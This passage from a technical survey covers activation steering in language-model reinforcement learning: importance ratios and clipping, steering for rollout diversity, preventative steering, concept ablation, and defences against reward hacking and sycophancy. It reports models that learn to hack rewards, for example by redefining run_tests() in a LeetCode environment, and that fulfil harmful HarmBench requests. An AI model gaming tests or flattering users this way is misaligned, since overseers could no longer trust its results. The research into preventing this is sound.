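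When the reward trains the vector itself, as with the vectors that *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) analyses, the natural choice is to leave the vector on during both generation and the update. Preventative steering, which keeps an unwanted behaviour out of the weights, turns the vector on only for the update. Methods that use steering to find better samples usually turn it on only during generation, because the finished model should work without the vector.

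### The importance ratio

An average over the plain policy can be rewritten as an average over the steered one by multiplying and dividing by $\tilde\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\sum_y \tilde\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde\pi_\theta}[w(y)\,f(y)].$$

The factor $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\tilde\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the importance ratio. Replacing $f$ with the policy gradient's $r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ gives the correct update for the plain policy from steered samples. The steered policy must give some probability to every output the plain policy can produce. This condition may fail if the sampler discards unlikely tokens.

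For the token with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 1/3. Steering made the token three times as common in the samples, so each occurrence counts a third as much. Ten such tokens in a row give

$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{59{,}049}\approx 0.00002,$$

and the rollout almost disappears from the update. If the only alternative to that token has probability 0.4 with steering and 0.8 without, its ratio is 2, and ten of those give 1,024. The ratios average exactly 1, but a few rollouts carry most of the weight. With ten independent choices like this, the mean squared ratio is about 165, so a thousand steered rollouts are worth roughly six plain ones.

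Exact ratios also limit what steering can achieve, because they leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. Suppose the plain policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the steered policy once in ten. A group of eight rollouts contains at least one success 0.8% of the time without steering and 57% of the time with it. Steered successes have an average weight of only 0.01, so the policy takes frequent small steps instead of rare large ones. Steering still helps, because a run may be too short for the plain policy to succeed even once.

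A trainer can avoid the extreme products by weighting each token by its own ratio. The tenth token in the example then gets a weight of 1/3 instead of 0.00002. But the plain policy would hardly ever have written the nine tokens before it. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) points out that this kind of ratio corrects the choice made at each point but not how often the policy reaches that point. The updates are less noisy, but they no longer match the plain policy's gradient exactly.

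Ignoring the ratio trains the policy to imitate the better steered samples and avoid the worse ones. The earlier proof that a baseline can't bias the update also no longer holds, because it relied on the gradient of the log-probability averaging to zero. In the example, the average gradient for the steered token's logit is $0.6\times0.8-0.4\times0.2=0.4$ rather than zero. A baseline that is too low therefore pulls the policy towards the steered behaviour even if every output earns the same reward. GRPO avoids this particular problem by subtracting the mean reward of the same steered group.

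### What clipping does

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples. To keep them small, it compares the new policy with the policy at the start of the batch,

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and uses $\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$ as the objective for each token. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. A token in a failed rollout stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%.

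If the trainer simply puts the steered probability in the denominator, $\rho_t$ starts far from 1 and clipping has a lopsided effect.

| Token | Starting ratio | In a successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made more likely by steering (0.2 to 0.6) | 1/3 | Gradient with weight 1/3 | No gradient |
| Made less likely by steering (0.8 to 0.4) | 2 | No gradient | Gradient with weight 2 |

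Every gradient remaining in the table moves the unsteered policy towards the steered one. The update can reinforce tokens that steering favoured but can't discourage them, so the policy partly learns to reproduce the vector's effect whether or not steering helped.

Zeng and colleagues keep the two ratios separate. They clip $\rho_t$ as usual, with the plain policy in both places, and multiply the result by a capped importance ratio:

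$$w_t=\min\left(c,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\tilde\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The cap $c$ prevents a few tokens from dominating the update but introduces some bias. With a cap of 1, the weight of 2 in the example would drop to 1, and the average weight would be 0.6. The cap doesn't raise small weights, so the tokens that steering promoted most still count least.

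### Steering for variety

Zeng and colleagues use steering to stop the eight rollouts for a problem from all failing in the same way. They group the activation differences between correct and incorrect answers into three clusters and use the mean of each cluster as a steering direction, which they update as the policy changes. A problem on which every rollout fails has no correct answers to compare, so the directions come from problems that the policy sometimes solves. The method relies on these directions also being useful for harder problems.

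A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters scored 55.7% on six visual mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 50.3% after ordinary GRPO. In more informative experiments on text with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Zeng and colleagues changed how they built the directions. All of these models answered without steering.

| Directions used while sampling | Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks |
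|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 25.5% |
| One random direction | 26.7% |
| Three, with correct and incorrect labels shuffled | 27.6% |
| Three random directions | 27.8% |
| Three learned directions, reversed | 27.9% |
| One learned direction | 28.1% |
| Three learned directions | 30.3% |

Reversed directions push the activations away from correct answers and towards incorrect ones, yet they still produced about half of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from sampling more varied rollouts, regardless of what the directions represent. The gap between learned and random directions is also fairly large. But some of these benchmarks have only 30 problems, so small differences in the table mean little.

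A separate test on a frozen vision-language model supports the explanation about variety. When two answers were sampled with different directions, at least one was correct 40.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% when both were sampled the same way. Individual answers were equally accurate in both cases.

The gains are smaller where ordinary training is already better. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on mathematics rose from 49.0% to 50.8%, and accuracy outside mathematics hardly changed. With two improved variants of GRPO, steering the 1.7-billion-parameter model added 1.3 and 1.7 points instead of 4.9. Steering adds little training time because the number of rollouts stays the same. Each training step took 7% longer for the vision-language model and 1% longer for the 1.7-billion-parameter text model.

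Raising the sampling temperature also makes rollouts more varied, but it adds randomness independently at each token. A fixed vector pushes a whole rollout in the same direction, so the rollout is more likely to take a different approach rather than just include a few odd words. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), which uses compressed versions of the policy instead of vectors, reports that changes held constant through a rollout helped considerably more than extra randomness at each token.

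Other methods perturb the model without a learned direction. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds random noise to the last hidden layer as a vision-language model processes the prompt. This changes the probabilities of the first generated token, and the model generates the rest of the rollout without noise. The noise shrinks to zero over training. *N-GRPO* (2026) instead mixes a token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) with those of tokens with similar meanings, because unrestricted noise can change what the text is about.

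### Eliciting a rare style

*VSPO* uses steering to teach a policy a style it rarely produces, such as expert-level explanation. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 200 of the policy's answers in two opposite styles and used the difference in mean activations as the vector. The steering strength varies within each group, and a rollout sampled at strength $a_i$ earns the reward

$$r_i=r_{\text{task}}+c\,a_i,$$

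so no judge has to assess the style during training. The reward assumes that stronger steering produced more of the style, without checking the text.

If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because the steering strengths differ. For strengths of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, the advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. They are the same for any positive $c$, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small style bonus therefore gives a wrong answer in the right style the same advantage as a large bonus would.

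Despite this, accuracy rose in the experiments with Qwen3-4B. A Claude judge assigned the style scores in the table, giving higher scores to more expert writing. The researchers report that the results hold with a different judge.

| Training for expert-level answers | MMLU-Pro: style | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MATH: style | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.5 | 75.1% |
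| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 43.1 | 74.0% |
| GRPO with a reward for the style | 30.6 | 63.5% | 27.0 | 75.2% |
| GRPO, with the style requested in the prompt only while sampling | 30.5 | 59.2% | 39.8 | 75.3% |
| GRPO with steered sampling | 64.3 | 75.4% | 46.1 | 83.6% |

Rewarding the style alone had little effect, probably because the groups contained few expert-level answers to reward. A similar effect occurred when the model was given misleading statements about the answer. The original model resisted these in only 23.6% of cases, which left many groups without a correct answer. Training with steered samples raised accuracy to 64.2%.

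*VSPO* does not use an importance ratio to correct for steering. The probability ratio in its update omits the steering vector from both the numerator and the denominator, so it starts at 1 however unlikely the unsteered policy was to write the text. The researchers call the samples on-policy because the current model generated them, but they are off-policy in the usual sense. The omission may do less harm here because the steering was mild. Even at the largest strength used in training, the unsteered model assigned steered answers a higher average likelihood per token than answers from prompting or rewriting, though a few tokens could still have extreme ratios.

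Zeng and colleagues corrected for steering and *VSPO* did not, but the two projects had different training goals. Neither project's main experiments compare the same training run with and without the correction, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice.

### Hints and a vector to replace them

Steering can help with problems on which every rollout fails, and so can putting a hint in the prompt. QUESTA shows the model the first half of a reference solution, which produces some successes and therefore a gradient. But these hints aren't available when the finished model is in use. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) found that removing the hints on training questions lowered the pass@8 of QUESTA-trained models (the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct) by 27.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

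One remedy uses a hint in the same way that Zeng and colleagues use the vector. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) replaces failed rollouts with correct ones generated with a hint, then updates the policy as if the prompt had contained only the question. The denominator of the importance ratio is the probability that the policy assigned to the text when the prompt included the hint.

Le and colleagues call their alternative Activation Steering for Hinting, or ASH. For each question, the unsteered model writes four answers with the hint and four without it. ASH then trains a vector to make the model, given only the plain question, favour the hinted answers. If $y^+$ is an answer written with the hint, $y$ is one written without it and $x$ is the plain question, the loss for the pair is

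$$-\log\sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\tilde\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\tilde\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with hinted answers as the preferred ones. The model's weights stay fixed during this step, and the loss doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct. Because a single vector has to work for every question, it can only capture what hinted answers have in common, such as a more orderly way of starting a problem, rather than individual solutions.

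The trainer then updates the weights with GRPO, with the vector off. It computes advantages separately for the hinted and plain groups, and each answer keeps the prompt that produced it. ASH never samples steered rollouts during training, so both groups are on-policy and the vector has no effect on the weights. The developer adds the vector only after training, at the model's middle layer, for every token of every answer.

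The table shows average pass@8 on four competition mathematics benchmarks. In SAGE and HILL, two other hint methods, the model or a copy of it writes the hint.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 45.9% | 13.7% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 35.7% | 50.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| QUESTA | 34.8% | 49.9% | 18.2% | 29.7% |
| SAGE | 36.3% | 51.7% | 19.8% | 31.6% |
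| HILL | 37.5% | 53.6% | 20.8% | 33.0% |
| ASH, vector removed | 35.7% | 51.3% | 18.9% | 30.5% |
| ASH, vector on | 39.5% | 55.8% | 22.6% | 35.2% |

With the vector on, ASH beat GRPO by 3.8 to 5.9 points and HILL by about 2. Without it, ASH scored below both SAGE and HILL for all four models, and the smaller Qwen model did no better than after ordinary GRPO. On the training questions, the vector recovered about half of what the Qwen models lost when the hints were removed. A developer who can always run the vector gets the full improvement, but the weights hold only a small part of it. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding a vector to the trained model at test time gained only 0.5 points, because the weights already held most of the benefit.

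ASH also had the best average for all four models on two benchmarks outside competition mathematics, Minerva and GPQA-Diamond. For the smaller Qwen model, Le and colleagues report a lead of 3.8 points over HILL. The lead over QUESTA, which did better than HILL on those two benchmarks, is 2.1 points. The vector also transferred to tasks that ASH never trained on, adding 3.7 to 9.1 points on logic questions and 1.5 to 3.0 on programming.

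Training took about 15 hours for the smaller Qwen model, compared with 10 for GRPO, 18 for SAGE and 20 for HILL. Le and colleagues refit the vector at every step to match the changing model. Since the vector never affects the weights, fitting it once at the end might work as well and take less compute. Their experiments don't test how much a similar vector would add to a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which would also be useful to know.

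They also show that the success rates of the hinted model and the steered model differ by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between their distributions over whole answers. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below 0.5, a very small divergence for an answer of hundreds of tokens. The benchmark results are much better evidence for the method.

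### Learning from failures without steering

When every rollout in a group is wrong, activations can supply a training signal without any change to the samples. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between correct and incorrect rollouts. They scored each wrong rollout by how far its activations lay along that direction, standardised the scores within the group, and added a tenth of the result to the rollout's advantage.

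After training with steering on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.7% under ordinary GRPO, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 84.5%, compared with 81.8%. On harder mathematics, the gains were 1.5 to 2.2 points. Programming results were mixed, and Qwen3-4B lost 2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that code needs a different steering direction.

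This avoids the importance ratio because the rollouts come from the plain policy. But it brings back the problem with using a probe as the reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, the method reinforces the ones that look most like correct answers. Keeping the added term small probably helps, as does the KL penalty that Chen and colleagues use.

### Too much steering

A vector that is too strong pushes the activations outside the range that the later layers can handle, and the text becomes incoherent. If all the steered rollouts fail, part of the group is wasted. The damage can be worse without an importance ratio to correct for the steering. A token with probability 0.5 under steering and 0.001 without it is sampled 500 times as often as it would be under the plain policy, but the update treats every sample as if it came from the plain policy. Ordinary clipping doesn't prevent this,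 because the ratio it clips compares two versions of the plain policy.

No single steering strength works in every case. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had shifted the activations of a robot-control model that takes images and instructions as input, then added multiples of that shift to the original model's activations.

| Strength | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
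|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 95.4% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.2% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1.0 | 84.4% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| 1.5 | 79.8% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| 2.0 | 73.2% | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The best strength for the object tasks was the worst for the goal tasks, where the steered model did worse than the unsteered one. These figures are for a finished model, but the same problem arises when sampling for training, where the policy also changes during the run. In *VSPO*, a fixed vector had a growing effect on style as training went on. The paper describes this as a natural curriculum, in which the samples become more ambitious as the policy improves. But it also means a strength that was safe at the first step may be too high later.

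Plain rollouts in every group serve as a baseline for the steered ones. If steered rollouts succeed much less often than plain ones, or their importance ratios become extreme, the trainer can lower the steering strength before the run degenerates.

Steering away from a behaviour has a different weakness. It can leave fewer examples of the behaviour in the samples for the update to discourage, and the finished model runs without the steering. This may partly explain why hacking stayed common when Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction during sampling.

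## Steering and ablation during the weight update

Adding a steering vector for an unwanted behaviour during the weight update can keep that behaviour out of the weights, even though the vector makes the behaviour more likely. A small example shows how this works.

### The idea in one equation

Suppose a model's output is $w+s$, where $w$ is a weight that starts at 0 and $s$ is the steering vector's contribution. The training data contain an unwanted trait, so the target is 1. With a squared error,

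$$L=\tfrac12\,(w+s-1)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=w+s-1.$$

Without steering, the gradient is −1 and training raises $w$ to 1. With $s=1$, the gradient is zero, so $w$ stays at 0. When the developer removes $s$ at deployment, the output is $w=0$, and the model does not show the trait.

Training always moves $w$ towards the target minus $s$, the strength of the steering vector. When the target is 1, steering at $s=0.6$ leaves $w$ at 0.4, and the model learns part of the trait. At $s=1.5$, $w$ ends at −0.5, and the finished model avoids the trait more than it did originally. Steering against the trait at $s=-1$ takes $w$ to 2, which is useful if the developer wants more of the trait. If the data never contained the trait, the target is 0, and steering at $s=1$ drives $w$ to −1.

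### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced this method as preventative steering in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are concept directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. During fine-tuning, the trainer adds the vector at every token of every forward pass,

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v,$$

and removes it before deployment. The best strength depends on the set-up. When *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used the method as a baseline, $\alpha=5$ worked better than $\alpha=1$.

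A follow-up experiment taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to the original level with 79% accuracy. Subtracting the vector from the finished model to reach the same level of hallucination cut accuracy to 37%. In a second test, the training data didn't encourage sycophancy or hallucination, and preventative steering pushed both from their normal levels to about zero, as the equation predicts when the target is 0.

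A vector can also have unintended effects on behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, then tested how they handled harmful requests. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89 to 100% on a measure of the trait. The table shows the results at the highest steering strength, 3. Attack success is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model fulfils.

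| Training data and model | Trait with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |

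The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. This is probably partly because the hallucination data had damaged refusals, since attacks succeeded far more often after training on it than after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may have prevented some of this damage. But the improvement didn't extend to every test. The Qwen models still complied with unsafe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest, about 25 to 43% of the time after strong hallucination steering.

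Steering changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 2.1 points in these settings, so a developer who checked only capabilities would have missed the changes in refusal. The small changes in the sycophancy rows could be noise, because each comes from a single run.

The traits remained much stronger than in the follow-up experiment. This may be partly because Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while the follow-up steered at every layer. The training data also differed.

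In a separate comparison across supervised settings, preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits at least as well as inoculation prompting, which requests the trait during training. Restoring the inoculation prompt after training also tended to bring back less of the trait in the steered models than in the inoculated ones. The choice of vector mattered in the sycophancy test, where a vector built from prompts similar to the task beat inoculation prompting, while one built from dissimilar prompts did worse. The comparison provides little evidence about broad misalignment, because it measured this with only eight questions, and even the models trained without protection gave misaligned answers just 1.4% and 2.6% of the time.

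### Deleting the concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept direction from the activations during training:

$$h\leftarrow h-(v^\top h)\,v.$$

Later layers can't read the concept along $v$, so training has to reduce the loss in some other way. Like preventative steering, the method was originally developed for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed text.

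Preventative steering removes the error that training would otherwise correct, whereas ablation blocks only one way of correcting it. Suppose the output is $a+b$, where $a$ passes through the concept direction and $b$ through other directions. If the target is 1 and ablation holds $a$ at 0, gradient descent still moves $b$ towards 1, so the model can learn the trait through those other directions.

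The linear network that Fel and colleagues analysed, in which a blocked concept returned along a new direction, also shows how fast this happens. An encoder $W$ processes the input, a projection $P$ deletes the concept's original direction, and an output vector $w$ produces the prediction. If $W_u$ is the part of the encoder that reads the unwanted input $x_u$, and $\delta$ is the prediction error, gradient descent changes it at the rate

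$$\dot W_u=-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u].$$

Just after the deletion, $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u]=-\beta_u$, where $\beta_u$ is the unwanted input's coefficient in the best linear predictor of the target. The new encoding therefore grows at a rate proportional to $\beta_u$. Concepts that are very useful for the task come back quickly, and these are the ones a developer most needs to block.

The results for image classifiers are consistent with this. Deleting the background direction worked nearly as well as training on balanced images when the layers below the intervention were frozen. It did worse than penalizing the output's dependence on the background when all the layers could change and the deletion acted in the middle of the network.

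### Steering in preference training

Bhalla and colleagues' "explaining away" account extends the equation from a single number to a policy's probabilities. Suppose the reward combines a useful quality, with score $c_g$, and an unwanted concept, with score $c_u$. The policy that maximises this reward under a KL penalty is

$$\log\pi_*=\log\pi_0+\tfrac1\beta\log c_g+\tfrac1\beta\log c_u+\text{constant}.$$

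If the steering vector already adds $\tfrac1\beta\log c_u$ to the log-probabilities, the weights only have to learn the term for the useful quality. Inoculation prompting, data filtering and subtracting the concept's score from the reward are also meant to keep the weights from learning $\tfrac1\beta\log c_u$.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of the preference pairs and the responses to 5% of the supervised training prompts to teach the model a trait, such as cheerfulness or working goblins into its answers. All the methods reduced the traits, although deleting individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. When the team tried to stop ordinary preference training from making the model overuse bold text, tables and emoji, token filtering and a changed reward restored the original formatting more consistently than steering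 did.

Methods that are equivalent in theory can still train a model differently. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also found this when comparing inoculation prompts with vectors built from the activation changes those prompts cause. Adding the vectors at every layer didn't reproduce the prompt's gradient, and the two gradients became less similar as the steering got stronger.

### Penalising reliance on a concept

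The methods differ more in Fel and colleagues' experiment with sycophancy. Preference training makes OLMo 3, an open language model, much more likely to give in when a user challenges its answer. Yet a language-model judge found fewer than 1% of the training pairs sycophantic, and in those pairs the sycophantic answer was rejected more often than chosen.

A likely explanation is that most of the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one. OLMo may learn the overall difference between the two models even when no single answer shows it. That would also explain why removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only a little.

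Reliance shaping addresses this by penalising how much an output depends on a concept. The method treats the part of the network above a chosen layer as a function $f(z)$ of the activation $z$. If $v$ is the concept direction, two ways to measure reliance are

$$\nu_{\text{gradient}}=v^\top\nabla f(z),\qquad \nu_{\text{gradient}\times\text{input}}=\big(v^\top\nabla f(z)\big)\big(v^\top z\big).$$

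The trainer adds the average of $\lambda\nu^2$ to the task loss. Suppose $f(z)=3z_1+z_2$, the activation is (2, 1), and the concept direction is (1, 0). The first measure is 3, because $f$ rises by 3 for each unit of the concept. The second measure is 6, the concept's total contribution to the output. Training can also lower the second measure by removing the concept from the activation, as happened with the image classifiers.

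For sycophancy, the output is the preference margin that DPO computes, which measures how much the trained model has shifted towards the preferred answer relative to the reference model. Training penalizes the sycophancy direction's influence on that shift. With the gradient-times-input measure, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 kept nearly all the benefits of preference training, while its sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training. The method also worked for OLMo 2 at 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 at 32 billion, with penalty strengths of the same order of magnitude.

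Preventative steering with the same direction did moderately well. Reward shaping, data filtering and inoculation prompting reduced sycophancy only by losing a corresponding share of the benefits, much like training with a lower learning rate. Fel and colleagues suspect these three methods need the trait to be visible somewhere in the data. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' formatting result, where the trait was easy to locate and filtering worked very well. However, some other measures of reliance failed to reduce sycophancy, so success also depends on the form of the penalty.

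This experiment used fixed preference pairs and never sampled from the policy during training. Reliance shaping also needs a differentiable output to penalise. In GRPO, the log-probability of the sampled rollout would be an obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether penalising it would prevent a hack.

### What changes in reinforcement learning

No published work seems to have tested preventative steering or concept ablation during the update in an ordinary reinforcement learning loop. The closest experiment, by Wu and Tang, removed a shortcut direction while the model generated its training samples, but hacking remained common.

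The supervised results may not carry over, because reinforcement learning has no fixed target and the policy produces its own data. Suppose a problem is so hard that only a hack earns a reward. The policy hacks with probability $p=\sigma(w+s)$, where $w$ is learned and $s$ is the steering. $w$ starts at −4, so the hack appears in 1.8% of unsteered rollouts. If a supervised example contains the hack, the gradient of its log-probability pushes $w$ up by $1-p$. With large groups, GRPO pushes $w$ up by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

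| Steering strength $s$ | Steered probability of the hack | Supervised push | GRPO push, vector on throughout | GRPO push, vector on only for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In supervised training, a stronger vector always weakens the push towards the hack. But when the vector is applied throughout GRPO, a moderate strength makes a rare hack common enough to reinforce, and the push nearly quadruples. The vector helps only when it makes the hack almost universal, so that few rollouts in a group differ. At a strength of 8, the push is initially as large as it is without steering, but it shrinks as training continues, whereas without steering it would grow.

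In this example, applying the vector only during the update doesn't weaken the push toward hacking. It reduces the gradient from the sampled hacks but increases the gradient from the honest failures, which GRPO discourages, by the same amount.

Clipping could change the result if the trainer divides the sample's probability under the steered model by its probability under the unsteered model that generated it. Clipping can then remove the gradients that reinforce behaviour favoured by the vector and keep those that discourage it. This might block the hack, but it would also block useful behaviour that the vector promotes.

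DPO is closer to supervised training in this respect. Its gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the preference margin. If the reference model runs without the vector and steering raises the margin from 0 to 4 on pairs that favour the trait, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.02. GRPO has no such factor, so success in preference training is limited evidence about how preventative steering would work with sampled rollouts.

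### Constraining how the model processes the prompt

A penalty on the prompt avoids some of these difficulties because the policy doesn't generate the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, adds a KL penalty for the prompt tokens only. With $\lambda$ for its strength, the loss can be written as

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\sum_{t\in\text{prompt}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

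A language model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, even though the trainer never uses those predictions. The penalty keeps these predictions close to the reference model's and does not constrain the response.

On three reward-hacking tasks, the penalty kept hack rates below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. True accuracy was at least as high as with standard training. These are very good results for a method that needs no monitor, no labelled hacks and no change to the reward.

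It isn't obvious why this should work. The penalty doesn't measure which responses are better, so a policy that could change its responses without changing its predictions on the prompt could hack without being penalized. The protection must come from the policy using the same weights for both. If learning to hack normally involves changing how the model represents the task, the penalty discourages that change.

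Two analyses support this explanation. Steering activations at the prompt tokens gave a better trade-off between hacking and accuracy than steering them at the response tokens. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it. Much of the tendency to hack therefore seems to be present before the model writes its first token.

The penalty might be less effective for an agent that discovers a loophole halfway through a long task, when the relevant information isn't in the original prompt. It also constrains predictions rather than activations directly, so training could still change the prompt's activations in ways that affect the response but barely change the predictions within the prompt.

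### Limiting the directions of the update

A developer can also restrict how the weights change. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train briefly on clean supervised examples and find the main directions of the resulting weight changes. They then project every reinforcement learning gradient onto those directions.

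This method acts on weights, but it also limits how activations can change. If a weight matrix changes by $\Delta W$, its output for an input activation $h$ changes by $\Delta W h$. The method keeps the output side of each projected gradient within the span of a few vectors, so a gradient step can change that layer's output only by a vector in that span.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

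| Training | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the policy learned to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps. With one direction, it didn't reach the same level of exploitation within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, it didn't hack until about step 200.

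The method may simply slow all learning, including learning to hack. The higher peak rewards are some evidence against this, but a projection onto random directions would have been a better control. The method also requires clean examples whose weight changes resemble those needed for the real task, and these may be difficult to find when reinforcement learning is supposed to teach something new. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

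### Routing gradients into a removable adapter

Gradient routing lets a model learn the unwanted behaviour but directs that learning to weights that the developer later deletes. One version, GRAFT, sends the updates from flagged harmful examples to a separate set of parameters. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested GRAFT in supervised training. GRAFT limited the unwanted behaviour, but in two of three models it preserved less of the desired behaviour than training with an invented label did.

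Routing doesn't need a label for every example. Once the removable weights begin to produce the unwanted behaviour, they also reduce the error on unlabelled examples of it, so the other weights have less to learn. Preventative steering relies on the same effect, but in routing the removable part is trained. Earlier work found that routing still worked with 40 to 50% of the labels missing.

A small 2026 experiment tried to replace the labels with a steering vector. It used Qwen3-4B and the LeetCode environment in which a policy can redefine `run_tests()`. The vector came from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions. Training updated two LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model), one of which was to be deleted afterwards.

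In the first results, routing with the vector reduced hacking from 32% to zero, but so did routing with a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves, and a random direction reduced it to 9%. Each early batch of the policy's own rollouts also contained about four ready-made hacks, added to save time. The vectors could therefore separate the added text from the policy's text without detecting hacks.

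When the policy generated all its own samples, direct routing failed because the vectors didn't identify hacks precisely enough. None of the label-free vectors scored above 0.5 on a measure that favours precision over recall, while a direction fitted to true labels reached 0.69. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction seems to have done better, separating hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, but they tested it on models that had already learned to hack, whereas this experiment started from the first checkpoint with both a hack and an honest solution. A precision-based measure also falls when hacks are rare, while AUROC doesn't depend on how common they are.

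The experiment then used the vector only to initialise the adapters. One adapter's initial weights were oriented towards hacking and the other's away from it, and both then learned through ordinary training. With both adapters active, the trained model hacked 52.9% of the time. Deleting the hack-oriented adapter lowered this to 19.5% and left a solve rate of 17.2%.

It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the vector. A control run reversed the two starting orientations, and the model that remained after the deletion hacked 22% of the time and solved 15% of problems. The difference from the original run is small for an evaluation on 32 prompts. Deleting half of the trained adapter weights may reduce hacking substantially whichever way they were initialised.

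## Learning the steering itself by reinforcement learning

Vectors trained by the reward stay in the finished model, unlike those used for sampling or for keeping a trait out of the weights. The training changes only these vectors. If such a small change gives most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, it also limits how much reinforcement learning can have altered the model.

### The update and its size

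Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation after layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The method adds the same vector at every token,

$$h_{\ell,t}\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}+s_\ell,$$

with each $s_\ell$ starting at zero. The policy gradient for the vector is

$$\nabla_{s_\ell}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\log\pi_{\theta,s}(y\mid x)\Big].$$

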